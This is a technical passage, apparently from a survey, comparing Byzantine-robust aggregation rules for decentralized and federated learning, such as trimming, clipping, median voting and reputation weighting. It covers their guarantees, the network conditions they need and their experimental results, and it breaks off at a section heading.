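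The two cliques are also an unusual case. In large random networks where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, Zhang and colleagues prove that r-robustness appears at the same density of links as r-connectivity, at a probability of about

(ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / n.

For 1,000 nodes and r = 3, which is enough for F = 1, the formula gives about 11 neighbours per node. It describes very large networks, so it is only a rough guide at this size.

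### Models with many parameters

W-MSR handles one number per node, but a model may have millions. Some methods ensure that the new model is a weighted average of whole honest models, but the number of neighbours they need grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) avoids this requirement by trimming each parameter separately.

ByRDiE works on one parameter at a time. A node with d_i neighbours discards the F largest and F smallest values that they send for parameter k, averages the rest with its own, and takes a gradient step:

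new x_i[k] = (sum of the kept values and its own) / (d_i − 2F + 1) − η g_i[k].

Unlike W-MSR, this rule removes F values from each end even if fewer than F lie above or below the node's own value. In the earlier example with F = 2, it would discard the 6 as well as the 4, though the average would still happen to be 6.

Updating one parameter per exchange is slow. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) applies the same formula to all the parameters in every round, so one exchange updates the whole model.

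#### What the proofs assume

Both analyses observe that if an attacker's value survives trimming, the node has discarded one honest value at or below it and another at or above it. The attacker's value is therefore a weighted average of those two, so the node's result is a weighted average of honest values alone. The weights sum to one at each node, but they change from round to round and attackers can influence them.

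Under the conditions below, the honest nodes still agree on a model, the one that is best for an unevenly weighted combination of their losses. Nobody chose these weights, and they produce the unintended tilt described earlier. Yang and Bajwa assume that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. This makes the tilt harmless, because every weighting then leads to the same best model as the amount of data grows.

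Uneven weights still waste data. In the analysis of ByRDiE, if each node has N examples, the effective sample size is N / Σ α_j², where α_j is the final weight of honest node j. With 90 honest nodes and 600 examples each, equal weights use all 54,000 examples. If two nodes had half the weight each, the network would learn as if it had only 1,200.

The other main assumptions are:

- The loss is convex for ByRDiE and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) for BRIDGE, which excludes neural networks.
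- There are at most F attackers in total.
- After someone deletes the attackers and any F further incoming links at each honest node, at least F + 1 nodes can still reach all the others.

The last condition serves the same purpose as robustness, and there is no known efficient way to check either. Yang and Bajwa observed that random networks often meet the condition when every node has more than 2F neighbours.

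#### Tests on handwritten digits

Yang and Bajwa tested BRIDGE in two settings. In the first, 100 nodes with 600 images each trained a linear classifier, and each pair of nodes had a 50% chance of a link. In the second, ten nodes with 500 images each trained a small neural network. The attackers sent random values, and every node's data came from the same distribution.

| Method | Linear classifier, 10 attackers | Neural network, 1 attacker |
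|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging without attackers | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Each node trains alone | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| Plain averaging under attack | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| ByRDiE under attack | 89.2% | – |
| BRIDGE under attack | 89.3% | 95.8% |

A node can always ignore its neighbours and train alone, so training alone is a useful baseline. BRIDGE beat it by 5.0 and 3.5 percentage points, and the neural-network result suggests that the method can work with losses its theory doesn't cover. But the attackers sent random values, which are easy to trim. In Fang and colleagues' test of the Dissensus attack, described earlier, a trimmed mean failed almost as badly as plain averaging.

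### Honest minorities

Trimming removes unusual values whether or not they come from attackers. Suppose eleven honest nodes are all neighbours of one another. For some parameter, nine hold 0 and two hold 3, perhaps because only those two have data on a rare disease. The average is 0.55, but with F = 2, each of the nine removes both 3s and stays at 0.

Each of the two unusual nodes removes two of the nine 0s it receives and averages the other seven with the two 3s, so it drops from 3 to 0.67 in one round. Its own gradients push it back up, but the averaging step keeps undoing what it learns. This happens without any attacker, and setting F high to be safe makes the problem worse, because nodes then discard the values of larger minorities too.

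This explains why ByRDiE and BRIDGE depend so much on the assumption that nodes' data are identically distributed. When nodes hold similar data, the values a node discards mostly reflect random variation, and other nodes can replace them. But the discarded values may be the only source of some knowledge if the data differ, as in the earlier experiment where two cliques held different digits.

Trimming each parameter separately creates another problem, because a node may keep one part of a neighbour's model and discard another. If three honest models are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the range guarantee allows (1, 1). Both numbers are within the honest range, but no weighted average of the three models equals (1, 1).

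### Finding a median by counting votes

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes one median over all participants instead of having each node trim its neighbours' values. Everyone receives the same result, so the attackers' positions in the network no longer matter. But participants must be able to exchange messages well beyond a small set of neighbours.

The method never needs to sort the models. For each parameter, it finds the median by repeatedly halving a range:

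1. The participants receive a threshold in the middle of the range.
2. Each answers 1 if its value is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise.
3. If more than half answer 1, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.
4. The search stops when the range is as narrow as the required precision.

Take the values 4, 5, 6, 7, 100 and 100 again, with a range from −128 to 128. At a threshold of 64, four of the six answer 1, so the search moves down. At 6, only three do, so it moves up, and it eventually settles on 7. If the attackers answered 1 every time instead, it would settle on 5. Sending a billion instead of 100 would gain them nothing, because each still has one vote. (Two attackers in six are more than Giskard's security permits, but the arithmetic is the same.)

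#### Holding each attacker to one vote

An attacker could cheat by answering 1,000 instead of 1. To prevent this without revealing anyone's answer, participants split their answers into coded shares and distribute them among a small, randomly chosen committee. The members jointly calculate b(1 − b) for each hidden answer b. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other answer with 0.

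The committees form a tree. Each adds up the answers it receives and passes the hidden total upwards. The top committee adds random noise to protect privacy, then reveals the count. The secret calculations work only if fewer than a quarter of each committee's members are malicious, so Giskard tolerates fewer than n/4 attackers among n participants. The vote limit applies to each participant, so an attacker who could register several identities would get several votes.

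Touat and colleagues prove that, before the privacy noise, the result for one parameter differs from the honest mean by at most

√((n − f) / (⌈n/2⌉ − f)) × σ + q/2,

where f is the number of attackers, σ is the standard deviation of the honest values and q is the precision of the search. With 24 attackers among 100 participants, the square root is 1.71. With none it is still 1.41, so most of this allowance covers the ordinary gap between a median and a mean. The error can grow with σ, however, which means that the guarantee weakens as honest models become more different. The privacy noise also shifts the counts and uses up some of the tolerance for attackers.

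#### Accuracy under attack

To test accuracy, Touat and colleagues ran the median search without the cryptography on 100 participants. Of these, 25 were malicious, just over the protocol's limit. The attackers saw every honest update and tuned their messages to the aggregation rule. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training. CAF is a more elaborate filter that uses how the updates vary together.

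| Task and data | Attack | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mildly uneven | Inner-product manipulation | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Digits, mildly uneven | A Little Is Enough | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Digits, very uneven | Inner-product manipulation | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Digits, very uneven | A Little Is Enough | 84% | 76% | 98% |
| Photographs, nearly even | Inner-product manipulation | 57% | 48% | 70% |
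| Photographs, mildly uneven | Inner-product manipulation | 21% | 26% | 59% |

In the very uneven digit data, about half the participants had a single class making up at least three-quarters of their images. CAF still reached 97% accuracy, so the honest updates contained enough information to learn from, which the median and the trimmed mean lost. Touat and colleagues consider CAF too computationally demanding to use when the calculations must be kept secret.

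Giskard does better when privacy matters. The usual alternative is for each participant to add noise to its update before sending it, which spreads out the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to detect. In a test with 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, Giskard was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under inner-product manipulation at the weakest privacy level, it reached 63.1% accuracy, against 16.0% for CAF with noisy updates. This test also simulated the noise without running the cryptography.

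#### Communication costs

Touat and colleagues calculated communication traffic by counting the messages each operation requires. For a single parameter, ten search steps and 10% attackers, the busiest participant sends and receives 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Its traffic grows about fivefold while the network grows a thousandfold. If one committee handled everyone's votes, its members' traffic would grow about 572-fold.

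Those figures are still very large for one parameter. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed Touat and colleagues assume, transferring 392 gigabytes takes about 52 minutes. In their analysis, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a single training round for a simple digit classifier with 7,850 parameters would take months. Allowing for more attackers also increases the amount of data, because committees must be larger to keep the malicious share of each below a quarter. With 20% attackers in a network of a million, the busiest participant's share of the data rises from 1.99 terabytes to 3.09 petabytes, again for one parameter.

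## How do defences that limit the attackers' total weight work?

A defence can be configured with an upper limit on the attackers' total weight in any honest node's average, instead of a limit on their number. Each honest node clips or trims its neighbours' models so that attackers within the limit can shift its model by only a limited amount. Whether that is enough depends on how well the honest nodes are connected to one another. In sparse networks, these defences are proven to tolerate only a very small attacker weight.

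### ClippedGossip

ClippedGossip is the clipping rule of He and colleagues described earlier. Before averaging, node i shortens any difference from a neighbour that exceeds a radius τ_i.

The radius involves a trade-off. Attackers with weight δ_i can shift the node by at most δ_i τ_i, so a small radius restrains them. But a small radius also shortens honest differences, which causes an error of at most 1/τ_i times the weighted sum of the squared honest distances. The two errors together are smallest when

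τ_i = √( (1/δ_i) Σ_(honest j) w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² ).

Let V be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. He and colleagues prove that after one round with this radius, the average squared distance from the old mean is at most

(1 − γ + √(32 δ_max))² V.

Here γ is the *spectral gap* of the honest network. If every honest node moved the weight it gives to attackers onto its own model, each round of averaging would multiply the honest models' distance from their mean by at most 1 − γ. The second term is the attackers' contribution.

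The bound guarantees progress only if δ_max is below γ²/32, which is 3.1% at γ = 1, the highest possible value. One of the networks in He and colleagues' experiments, a small grid with wrap-around edges, has γ = 0.131, which lowers the limit to 0.05%. They describe ClippedGossip as provably robust with γ = 0.35 and 10% attackers, but with the constants in their proof, the limit at that γ is 0.4%. They say a more careful proof could improve the constants.

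A more serious problem is that no node can calculate the radius. The formula requires the honest neighbours' distances and the attackers' weight, but a node doesn't know which neighbours are honest. If it did, it could ignore the others. He and colleagues used a fixed radius in most of their experiments. They also propose estimating it from the nearest neighbours, but the estimate leaves out the division by δ_i. That omission alone shrinks the radius to about a third when δ_i is 1/10. The proof covers neither the fixed radius nor the estimate. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy was similar for fixed radii between 0.1 and 10, so the exact value may not matter much in practice.

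### Robust sums of differences

Gaucher and colleagues separate the choice of rule from the analysis of the network. Node i calculates its difference from each neighbour, z_j = x_i − x_j, combines the differences with some rule F and moves by the result:

new x_i = x_i − η F(differences, edge weights).

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. An advantage of working with differences is that honest gossip leaves the network's mean unchanged when edge weights are the same in both directions, because whatever node i gains from node j, node j loses. A robust average of the models themselves lacks this balance and, in a sparse network, can produce the unintended tilt described earlier.

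F is a *(b, ρ)-robust sum* if, whenever the attackers' edge weights add up to at most b,

‖F − Σ_(honest j) w_ij z_j‖² ≤ ρ b Σ_(honest j) w_ij ‖z_j‖².

The left side is the squared error compared with what the honest neighbours alone would have produced. The right side is zero when those neighbours all agree with the node, so the error must then be zero too, which clipping with a fixed radius does not guarantee. A lower ρ means a better rule. Since the node doesn't know who is honest, the inequality has to hold for every possible group of attackers with total weight up to b.

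#### CS+

*CS+*, the adaptive clipping rule described earlier, sets the threshold τ so that neighbours with a total weight of at least 2b lie at or beyond it. With unit weights, τ is the 2b-th largest distance.

The factor of two ensures that the rule clips enough honest neighbours. Ignoring ties, attackers account for at most b of the clipped weight, so honest neighbours account for between b and 2b. The attackers' pull is at most bτ. The clipped honest neighbours each still pull with length τ and have a total weight of at least b, so their remaining pull is at least as large. The total error is therefore no larger than if the node had lost the clipped honest neighbours completely and the attackers had done nothing. Those neighbours have a weight of at most 2b, which leads to ρ = 2.

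#### Trimming by weight

The second practical rule removes the farthest neighbours up to a total weight of b and adds up the rest. If the last neighbour does not fit within b, the rule removes only part of its weight. An attacker's weight stays in the sum only if the rule removes at least as much weight from honest neighbours that are at least as far away. The node then loses an honest difference and gains a false one of up to the same length. This can double the error and quadruple its square, so ρ = 4. In a fully connected network with equal weights, the rule is the same as the older nearest-neighbour averaging.

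#### The ideal rule

A rule that clipped honest neighbours with a weight of exactly b would have ρ = 1, but like ClippedGossip's radius, it requires knowing who is honest. ClippedGossip with its ideal radius has ρ = 4, so its guarantee is weaker than that of CS+ even though it uses information that no node has. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any practical rule can reach ρ = 1.

#### A worked comparison

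Suppose a node has one attacker and four honest neighbours, which are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the same direction. Each of the five has a weight of 0.1, b is 0.1 and η is 1. The honest neighbours alone would move the node by 1.0. The table compares the limit from the definition with the largest error the attacker can cause.

| Rule | Usable in practice? | Largest error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
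| Ideal rule (ρ = 1) | No | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| CS+ (ρ = 2) | Yes | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal radius (ρ = 4) | No | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Trimming by weight (ρ = 4) | Yes | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The attacker does the most damage under trimming by placing its model just under 4 away on the opposite side. The rule then removes the honest neighbour at 4 and keeps the attacker, so the node moves by only 0.2. At 10, the rule would remove the attacker and there would be no error. Trimming can therefore look perfect when tested against a poorly chosen attack, as Gaucher and colleagues warn. CS+ limits the attacker in both cases but never removes it completely.

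### The condition on the network

Gossip among the honest nodes reduces their disagreement in each round, and the errors of F restore some of it. Let D be the sum, over all links between honest nodes, of the edge weight times the squared difference between the two models. Let μ_max be the largest eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian matrix. If η is at most 1/μ_max, the total squared distance from the mean falls by at least

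η D (1 − 2ρb/μ2),

where μ2 is the honest network's algebraic connectivity. The honest nodes therefore approach agreement whenever

2ρb < μ2.

One round also brings them closer to their original mean if 2ρb < μ2, since their average squared distance from it falls from V to at most (1 − η(μ2 − 2ρb)) V. This condition becomes 4b < μ2 for CS+, 8b < μ2 for trimming by weight and 2b < μ2 for the ideal rule.

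Nodes can choose suitable weights without knowing the whole network. With Metropolis weights, no eigenvalue exceeds 2, so η = 1/2 is always safe. But nodes cannot check the condition, because μ2 describes the honest network and so depends on which nodes are attackers.

Attackers can also send nothing and leave their neighbours waiting. Gaucher and colleagues therefore let a node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. In their simplest analysis, this doubles ρ, so CS+ would need 8b < μ2.

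### Why no defence can guarantee more

No algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network where 2b is at least μ2. Gaucher and colleagues prove this with a network of three cliques of m nodes each. Every node also has k links to each of the other two cliques, and all edge weights are 1. One clique consists entirely of attackers, but the honest nodes don't know which. Each honest node therefore has an attacker weight of b = k, and the two honest cliques together have μ2 = 2k, which equals 2b.

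Suppose the nodes in clique A hold 0, clique B also reports 0 and clique C reports 10. The attackers may be in C, in which case the honest nodes already agree and any movement would make things worse. A robust algorithm must therefore keep A at 0.

Now suppose that A and B are both honest, but A holds 0 and B holds 10. The attackers in C tell A that they hold 0 and tell B that they hold 10. Each honest clique sees one clique that agrees with it and one that does not, as before, so neither ever moves towards the other. The attack needs point-to-point messages, since C has to tell A and B different things.

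Having more honest neighbours does not help. The argument still works with k = 1 and m = 1,000, where each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and one attacker. When k = m, the network is fully connected and the result is the classic requirement that fewer than a third of the nodes are attackers.

The theorem shows that there is a network with 2b ≥ μ2 on which every algorithm fails. A guarantee that refers only to μ2 and b therefore cannot extend to 2b ≥ μ2, but a guarantee based on another property of the network might still cover some of the other networks in that range.

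Whether a network is connected enough to resist attack can depend on how connectivity is measured. A ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to the six nearest on either side, is 3-robust, so W-MSR, the trimming rule from the previous section, brings the honest nodes to agreement with F = 1 if none of them has more than one attacking neighbour. But the ring's algebraic connectivity, μ2, is only about 0.004, far below what any guarantee based on μ2 would need for one attacker of unit weight. W-MSR's guarantee is weaker, because the nodes may agree on any value in the honest range, whereas Gaucher and colleagues require them to get closer to the honest mean. The relationship between graph robustness and algebraic connectivity is an open question.

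### Ten honest nodes

The next table applies the conditions to ten honest nodes with unit edge weights. The last three columns give the maximum number of attackers each honest node can have as neighbours.

| Honest network | Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Ideal rule | CS+ | Trimming by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links to the two nearest on each side | 4 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
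| Links to the three nearest on each side | 6 | 4.38 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

When all ten are neighbours, μ2 is 10. The general limit, 2b < 10, allows up to four attackers. CS+ guarantees progress against up to two, because its guarantee requires 4b < 10. In larger fully connected networks, CS+ tolerates attackers making up just under a fifth of all nodes, and trimming tolerates just under a ninth.

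The ring has μ2 = 2 − 2 cos 36°, or about 0.38, so b would have to be below 0.19 under the ideal rule and below 0.1 under CS+, but a single ordinary attacker link has a weight of 1. Scaling down all the edge weights doesn't help, because μ2 and b shrink by the same factor. The weight of attacker links would have to fall relative to that of honest ones, and a designer who could arrange that would have little need for a defence. A ring of honest nodes needs many extra links before CS+ covers even one attacker per neighbourhood.

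### How errors build up

A server can give all clients the same model after one exchange. Gossip takes many rounds to bring nodes to agreement, and the attackers can shift the honest nodes' mean a little in each round. These shifts add up even as the disagreement between nodes shrinks to zero.

Two ratios determine how far the mean can drift. Let s = 2ρb/μ2, the share of the tolerance that the attackers use up, and g = μ2/μ_max, which is 1 for a fully connected network with equal weights and small for a poorly connected one. Gaucher and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the disagreement V by at most 1 − g(1 − s). Over any number of rounds, the squared drift of the mean is at most

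g s V / (1 − √(1 − g(1 − s)))².

In the fully connected network of ten honest nodes, with one attacker and CS+, s is 0.4 and g is 1. After one round, the average squared distance from the original mean is at most 0.4V. After many rounds, the nodes agree, but the bound on the squared drift is about 3V, so they could agree on a value farther from the original mean than they typically were at the start.

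The network with six honest neighbours per node also satisfies the condition for one attacker, but its guarantees are much weaker. Its s is 0.91 and its g is 0.51, so disagreement may fall by only about 4% a round, and the bound on the squared drift exceeds 900V. This is only an upper bound, so attackers may not be able to do nearly that much damage. But when a network barely satisfies the condition, its nodes are guaranteed to agree, with almost no guarantee about the value they reach.

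#### Heterogeneous data

In training, the honest nodes' gradients pull their models apart again after every round of gossip if their data differ. The attackers then always have some disagreement to exploit. With one round of gossip per gradient step, Gaucher and colleagues' bound on the squared size of the honest mean gradient after long training is proportional to

ζ² / (g²(1 − s)²),

where ζ² measures heterogeneity. With enough rounds of gossip between gradient steps, it becomes proportional to s ζ² / (g(1 − s)²), at the cost of more communication. The extra rounds help because they bring the models close together before the next gradient step. The first bound stays above zero even without attackers, so it must be loose when there are few of them. Both disappear when all honest nodes have the same data distribution.

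The ClippedGossip bound from He and colleagues has a similar form, δ_max ζ²/γ². All these methods also use momentum, which reduces the random variation in the gradients but not the differences between nodes' data.

### IOS

*Iterative outlier scissor* (IOS) combines a limit on the number of attackers with a weighted average. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* introduced it. Each node estimates how many of its neighbours are attackers, q, and repeats two steps q times:

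1. It calculates the weighted average of all the models it still trusts, including its own.
2. It discards the neighbour's model farthest from that average.

The result is the weighted average of what remains. The node never discards its own model.

In the earlier example, a node holds 5 and receives 4, 6, 7, 100 and 100, with equal weights and q = 2. The first average is 37, so the node discards one 100. The second average is 24.4, so it discards the other 100 and ends at 5.5, the honest average, whereas W-MSR ended at 6. If both attackers send 9 instead, the first average is 6.67 and the node discards the honest 4. It then discards one 9 and ends at 6.75, with the other 9 still in the average.

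IOS starts from doubly stochastic weights, usually Metropolis weights. Its output stays close to a weighted average of the honest models, and the weights in that average are also doubly stochastic, so the method avoids unintentionally favouring some honest models over others.

The general guarantee behind IOS requires the rule's output to differ from the honest nodes' weighted average by at most c times the largest deviation of any honest node from that average, where c is a constant below λ/(8√N). N is the number of honest nodes, and λ measures their connectivity and equals 1 in a fully connected network with equal weights. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, c is always above 1, so the guarantee never applies to them. For IOS in a fully connected network, c grows in proportion to p/(1 − 3p), where p is the attackers' share of the nodes. A small enough share satisfies the condition,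 but the condition becomes stricter as the network grows because of the √N term.

### Remove-then-Clip

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, replace ClippedGossip's radius with one that a node can calculate. The node first removes its farthest neighbours, up to a total weight of δ_max, and uses its own model in their place. It then clips the remaining neighbours S with the radius

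τ_i = √( (1/δ_max) Σ_(j in S) w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² ).

This is ClippedGossip's formula with the remaining neighbours in place of the honest ones. Some remaining neighbours may be attackers, but the attackers' models can be no farther away than those the node removed.

The drawback of Remove-then-Clip is that its guarantee is looser than that of ClippedGossip with its ideal radius. The squared error in one round is at most 4δ_i times the weighted sum of the squared honest distances for ClippedGossip, and at most 10δ_max times the largest squared honest distance for Remove-then-Clip. In the example with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the limit on the error is 1.10 for ClippedGossip and 4.0 for Remove-then-Clip, which is four times the honest neighbours' total pull.

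The largest actual error in that example is much smaller, at 0.8. When all neighbours have equal weight and δ_max allows for one attacker, the radius is at least the distance of the farthest survivor, so the second step never clips anything and Remove-then-Clip is identical to trimming by weight. Clipping can change the result only when δ_max exceeds the weight of a single neighbour.

For training, Yang and Ghaderi prove the same kind of result as He and colleagues. The remaining error is proportional to δ_max ζ²/γ², provided δ_max is at most some unspecified multiple of γ². Their ζ² also limits how unusual any honest node can be, which is a stronger assumption than a limit on the average.

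The next table compares the guarantees for 100 fully connected honest nodes with equal weights. The row for IOS uses Gaucher and colleagues' version of its condition, 8b√N ≤ μ2.

| Defence | Attackers covered |
|---|---|
| IOS | 1 |
| ClippedGossip with ideal radius, He and colleagues' proof | 3 |
| ClippedGossip with ideal radius, Gaucher and colleagues' proof | 12 |
| Trimming by weight | 12 |
| CS+ | 24 |
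| Ideal rule | 49 |

The two rows for ClippedGossip describe the same algorithm, so part of the spread comes from the quality of the proofs rather than of the defences. IOS may well withstand many more attackers than its row shows.

### Experiments with ClippedGossip

He and colleagues tested whether δ_max/γ² predicts the damage in gossip without training. Of four honest nodes, two started at 0 and two at 200, and two attackers used the Dissensus attack, which pushes neighbours apart. Across many combinations of link weights, ClippedGossip's error rose almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², and neither δ_max nor 1/γ² alone explained it as well. The unweighted trimmed mean and unweighted median had large errors throughout. A weighted trimmed mean did better than both but worse than ClippedGossip. These tests used the ideal radius, so they support the theory more than they support the version of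 ClippedGossip that nodes could actually run.

He and colleagues trained models on MNIST handwritten digits using two networks, a random one with ten honest nodes and a grid with nine, each with two attackers. The data differed between nodes. ClippedGossip performed best under all the attacks they tried, including A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation, and the geometric median came second.

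In another test, five honest nodes formed a ring with eleven attackers around them, and one honest node had three attacking neighbours and only two honest ones. ClippedGossip worked, while the geometric median and the trimmed mean failed. However, all the honest nodes had similar data and the clipping radius was only 0.1, so a node could learn well by mostly ignoring its neighbours.

He and colleagues trained two cliques of ten nodes, joined by a single link and with no attackers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the data were spread evenly, the average model within each clique reached over 80% accuracy under the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The average model over both cliques stayed below 30%, because the cliques had settled on different models that did not combine well. Measuring accuracy only at individual nodes would have hidden this failure. Under ClippedGossip,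 the average model over both cliques was at least as accurate as the average models within each clique.

### Experiments with Remove-then-Clip

Yang and Ghaderi used MNIST with 30 nodes, where each pair had a 50% chance of a link. They sorted the images by label before dividing them among the nodes, so most nodes saw only a few different digits. The largest attacker weight was 0.2 with five attackers and 0.3 with ten. The table shows Remove-then-Clip's lead, in percentage points, over ClippedGossip and RFA, a form of geometric median.

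| Model and attackers | Attack | Lead over ClippedGossip | Lead over RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5 | Inner-product manipulation | 10 | 14 |
| | A Little Is Enough | 6 | 3 |
| | Dissensus | 9 | 6 |
| Neural network, 5 | Inner-product manipulation | 10 | 10 |
| | A Little Is Enough | 5 | 7 |
| | Dissensus | 13 | 14 |
| Neural network, 10 | Inner-product manipulation | 26 | 22 |
| | A Little Is Enough | 4 | 7 |
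| | Dissensus | 35 | 26 |

The lead grows with the number of attackers, except under A Little Is Enough. That attack keeps its messages close to the honest models, so removing the farthest neighbours helps less.

Remove-then-Clip has a looser guarantee than ClippedGossip but did better in every test. ClippedGossip's guarantee assumes the ideal clipping radius, which a real node cannot use. Yang and Ghaderi do not report which radius they used in the tests, so a poorly chosen one may explain some of Remove-then-Clip's lead. The attacker weights were also far above 3.1%, the most that ClippedGossip's original proof could cover.

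### Experiments with CS+

Gaucher and colleagues tested CS+, trimming by weight, ClippedGossip and IOS on the kind of network they used in the impossibility proof. For MNIST, the honest nodes formed two cliques of 13, and each node had eight links to the other clique, which gives μ2 = 16. On this network, the guarantee for trimming covers one attacking neighbour per honest node, and the guarantee for CS+ covers up to three. No algorithm can guarantee an improvement when each honest node has eight or more attacking neighbours. The experiments used from one to eleven attacking neighbours per honest node.

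Gaucher and colleagues sent each honest node its own attack message, with the strength chosen to shift that node the most, which made the attacks harder to filter out than fixed ones. Spectral Heterogeneity, which pushes the two cliques apart, did more damage to trimming, ClippedGossip and IOS than Dissensus or A Little Is Enough did. CS+ was highly resilient in the same setting. They conclude that the theory correctly predicts the order of the methods' breaking points and that trimming fails well before the general limit.

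The plain averaging tests used six random seeds per setting, but each training result comes from a single run. The network also suits the theory unusually well, because it was built so that the exact breaking point is 2b = μ2. CS+ might have a smaller advantage on networks where μ2 is a poor guide to what attackers can do.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 16 honest nodes in two cliques of eight, trained for 5,000 steps. Each node had six links to the other clique, so μ2 = 12. The paper gives the attacker weight as 1 in one place and 3 in another. A weight of 1 is within the guarantees of both CS+ and trimming, while 3 is exactly the limit of the guarantee for CS+. Under the Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks, changes in training loss did not always show up in test accuracy. An attack can therefore keep the honest models apart, as these two aim to do, without making each model much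 worse at classifying images.

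## What if the number of attackers is not known?

Trimming needs a number F as a setting, and CS+ needs a weight b. In a real network, nobody knows the true values, so the designer has to guess. Several newer methods are designed to avoid this guess by identifying attackers from their behaviour, drawing new neighbours at random every round, or adapting during training. Each still relies on some other limit, usually that attackers are in the minority.

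### Guessing too low or too high

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse guesses of the number of attackers when a server coordinates training. Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of attackers and f̂ the number the server allows for. An aggregation rule is robust to f̂ attackers if, for every group of n − f̂ clients, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean is at most κ times the group's variance.

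If f̂ is too low, this property may give no protection. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any f̂, some rule has the property but can make unlimited errors when there are more than f̂ attackers. The trimmed mean is an example, as the earlier cases with F = 1 and two attackers showed. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't use f̂ and works against any minority of attackers. But without attackers, its worst-case error is as large as that of a trimmed mean with the highest possible f̂.

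Guessing too high also has a cost, which a small case illustrates. Suppose 16 clients are all honest, the server allows for four attackers, and four clients send 1 while twelve send 0. The four might be attackers, in which case the honest clients agree exactly and the rule must return 0. But the true mean is 1/4, so the squared error is 1/16. The variance is 3/16, so κ must be at least 1/3. If f of the clients that send 0 are attackers, the same calculation gives

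κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

This bound rises with f̂. A version of Krum comes within a factor of 84 of the bound by first replacing each input with the average of its n − f̂ nearest inputs, a step called *nearest-neighbour mixing*.

In training, the worst-case remaining squared gradient is proportional to the same fraction times the heterogeneity ζ². So if the honest clients have identical data and compute exact gradients, overestimating the number of attackers does not increase the remaining gradient in this analysis.

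Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers allowed for | None present, very uneven data | None present, nearly even data | Four present, very uneven data | Four present, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

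Underestimating the number of attackers by one was disastrous, even though the attackers sent independent random noise. With four attackers and f̂ = 3, an extreme value survives only where all four attackers' values fall on the same side of the honest values, which happens for about one parameter in eight. Coordinated attackers could make this happen for every parameter. Overestimating the number reduced accuracy only slightly when the data were distributed almost evenly, but by up to 22 percentage points when the distribution was very uneven.

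In a network without a server, overestimating the number of attackers can also invalidate a guarantee. For ten honest nodes that are all neighbours, CS+ requires 4b < 10. If the designer allows for three attackers, the guarantee no longer applies, even if there is only one attacker.

### Reputation

Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, propose A-RepC, in which nodes reduce the weight of neighbours whose messages repeatedly stand out. It covers gossip on vectors, without any training. In each round, node i does the following:

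1. It takes the median of its neighbours' messages, separately for each coordinate.
2. It gives neighbour j a loss l_ij, the largest difference in any coordinate between j's message and the median.
3. It updates a fading record, L_ij = λ × (old L_ij) + l_ij, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the node forgets.
4. It gives j the weight p_ij = max(0, c − η L_ij). Here η sets how strictly the node treats deviations, and the node picks c so that the weights sum to one.
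5. It moves to (1 − α) x_i + α Σ_j p_ij x_j, where α is a step size.

If ηL is 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 for four neighbours, then c is 0.4 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the last neighbour has no influence.

A-RepC doesn't need the number of attackers as a setting, but more than half of each honest node's neighbours must be honest, or attackers could control the median. The honest nodes must also form a connected network, and attackers' messages must have a limited size. The convergence theorem requires η to be below a limit that depends on this size, the shape of the honest network and the number of links from attackers. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore still needs to know something about the attackers.

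Under these conditions, the disagreement among honest nodes shrinks to a bounded level. It is guaranteed to shrink to zero only if every attacker's message stays at least a certain distance from the honest average.

In the first test, 50 honest nodes and ten attackers exchanged vectors of four numbers, and each attacker kept sending one fixed vector. A-RepC was about as accurate as four other methods, including W-MSR. It also reduced the attackers' weights to zero and kept the honest nodes' weights nearly equal.

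The second test used ten devices on a Wi-Fi network, six of them attackers, with vectors of 20 numbers. Two attackers sent random vectors. The other four sent each neighbour's own message back to it, but added 100 to one coordinate every tenth round. A-RepC converged close to the honest nodes' initial average, while W-MSR and two older methods that adjust weights diverged. W-MSR had F = 1, although one honest node had two attacking neighbours, so the comparison mainly shows the harm of setting F too low. The test gives little support to A-RepC's theorem, because its settings exceed the theorem's limit on η by a factor of more than fifty.

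### A statistical test

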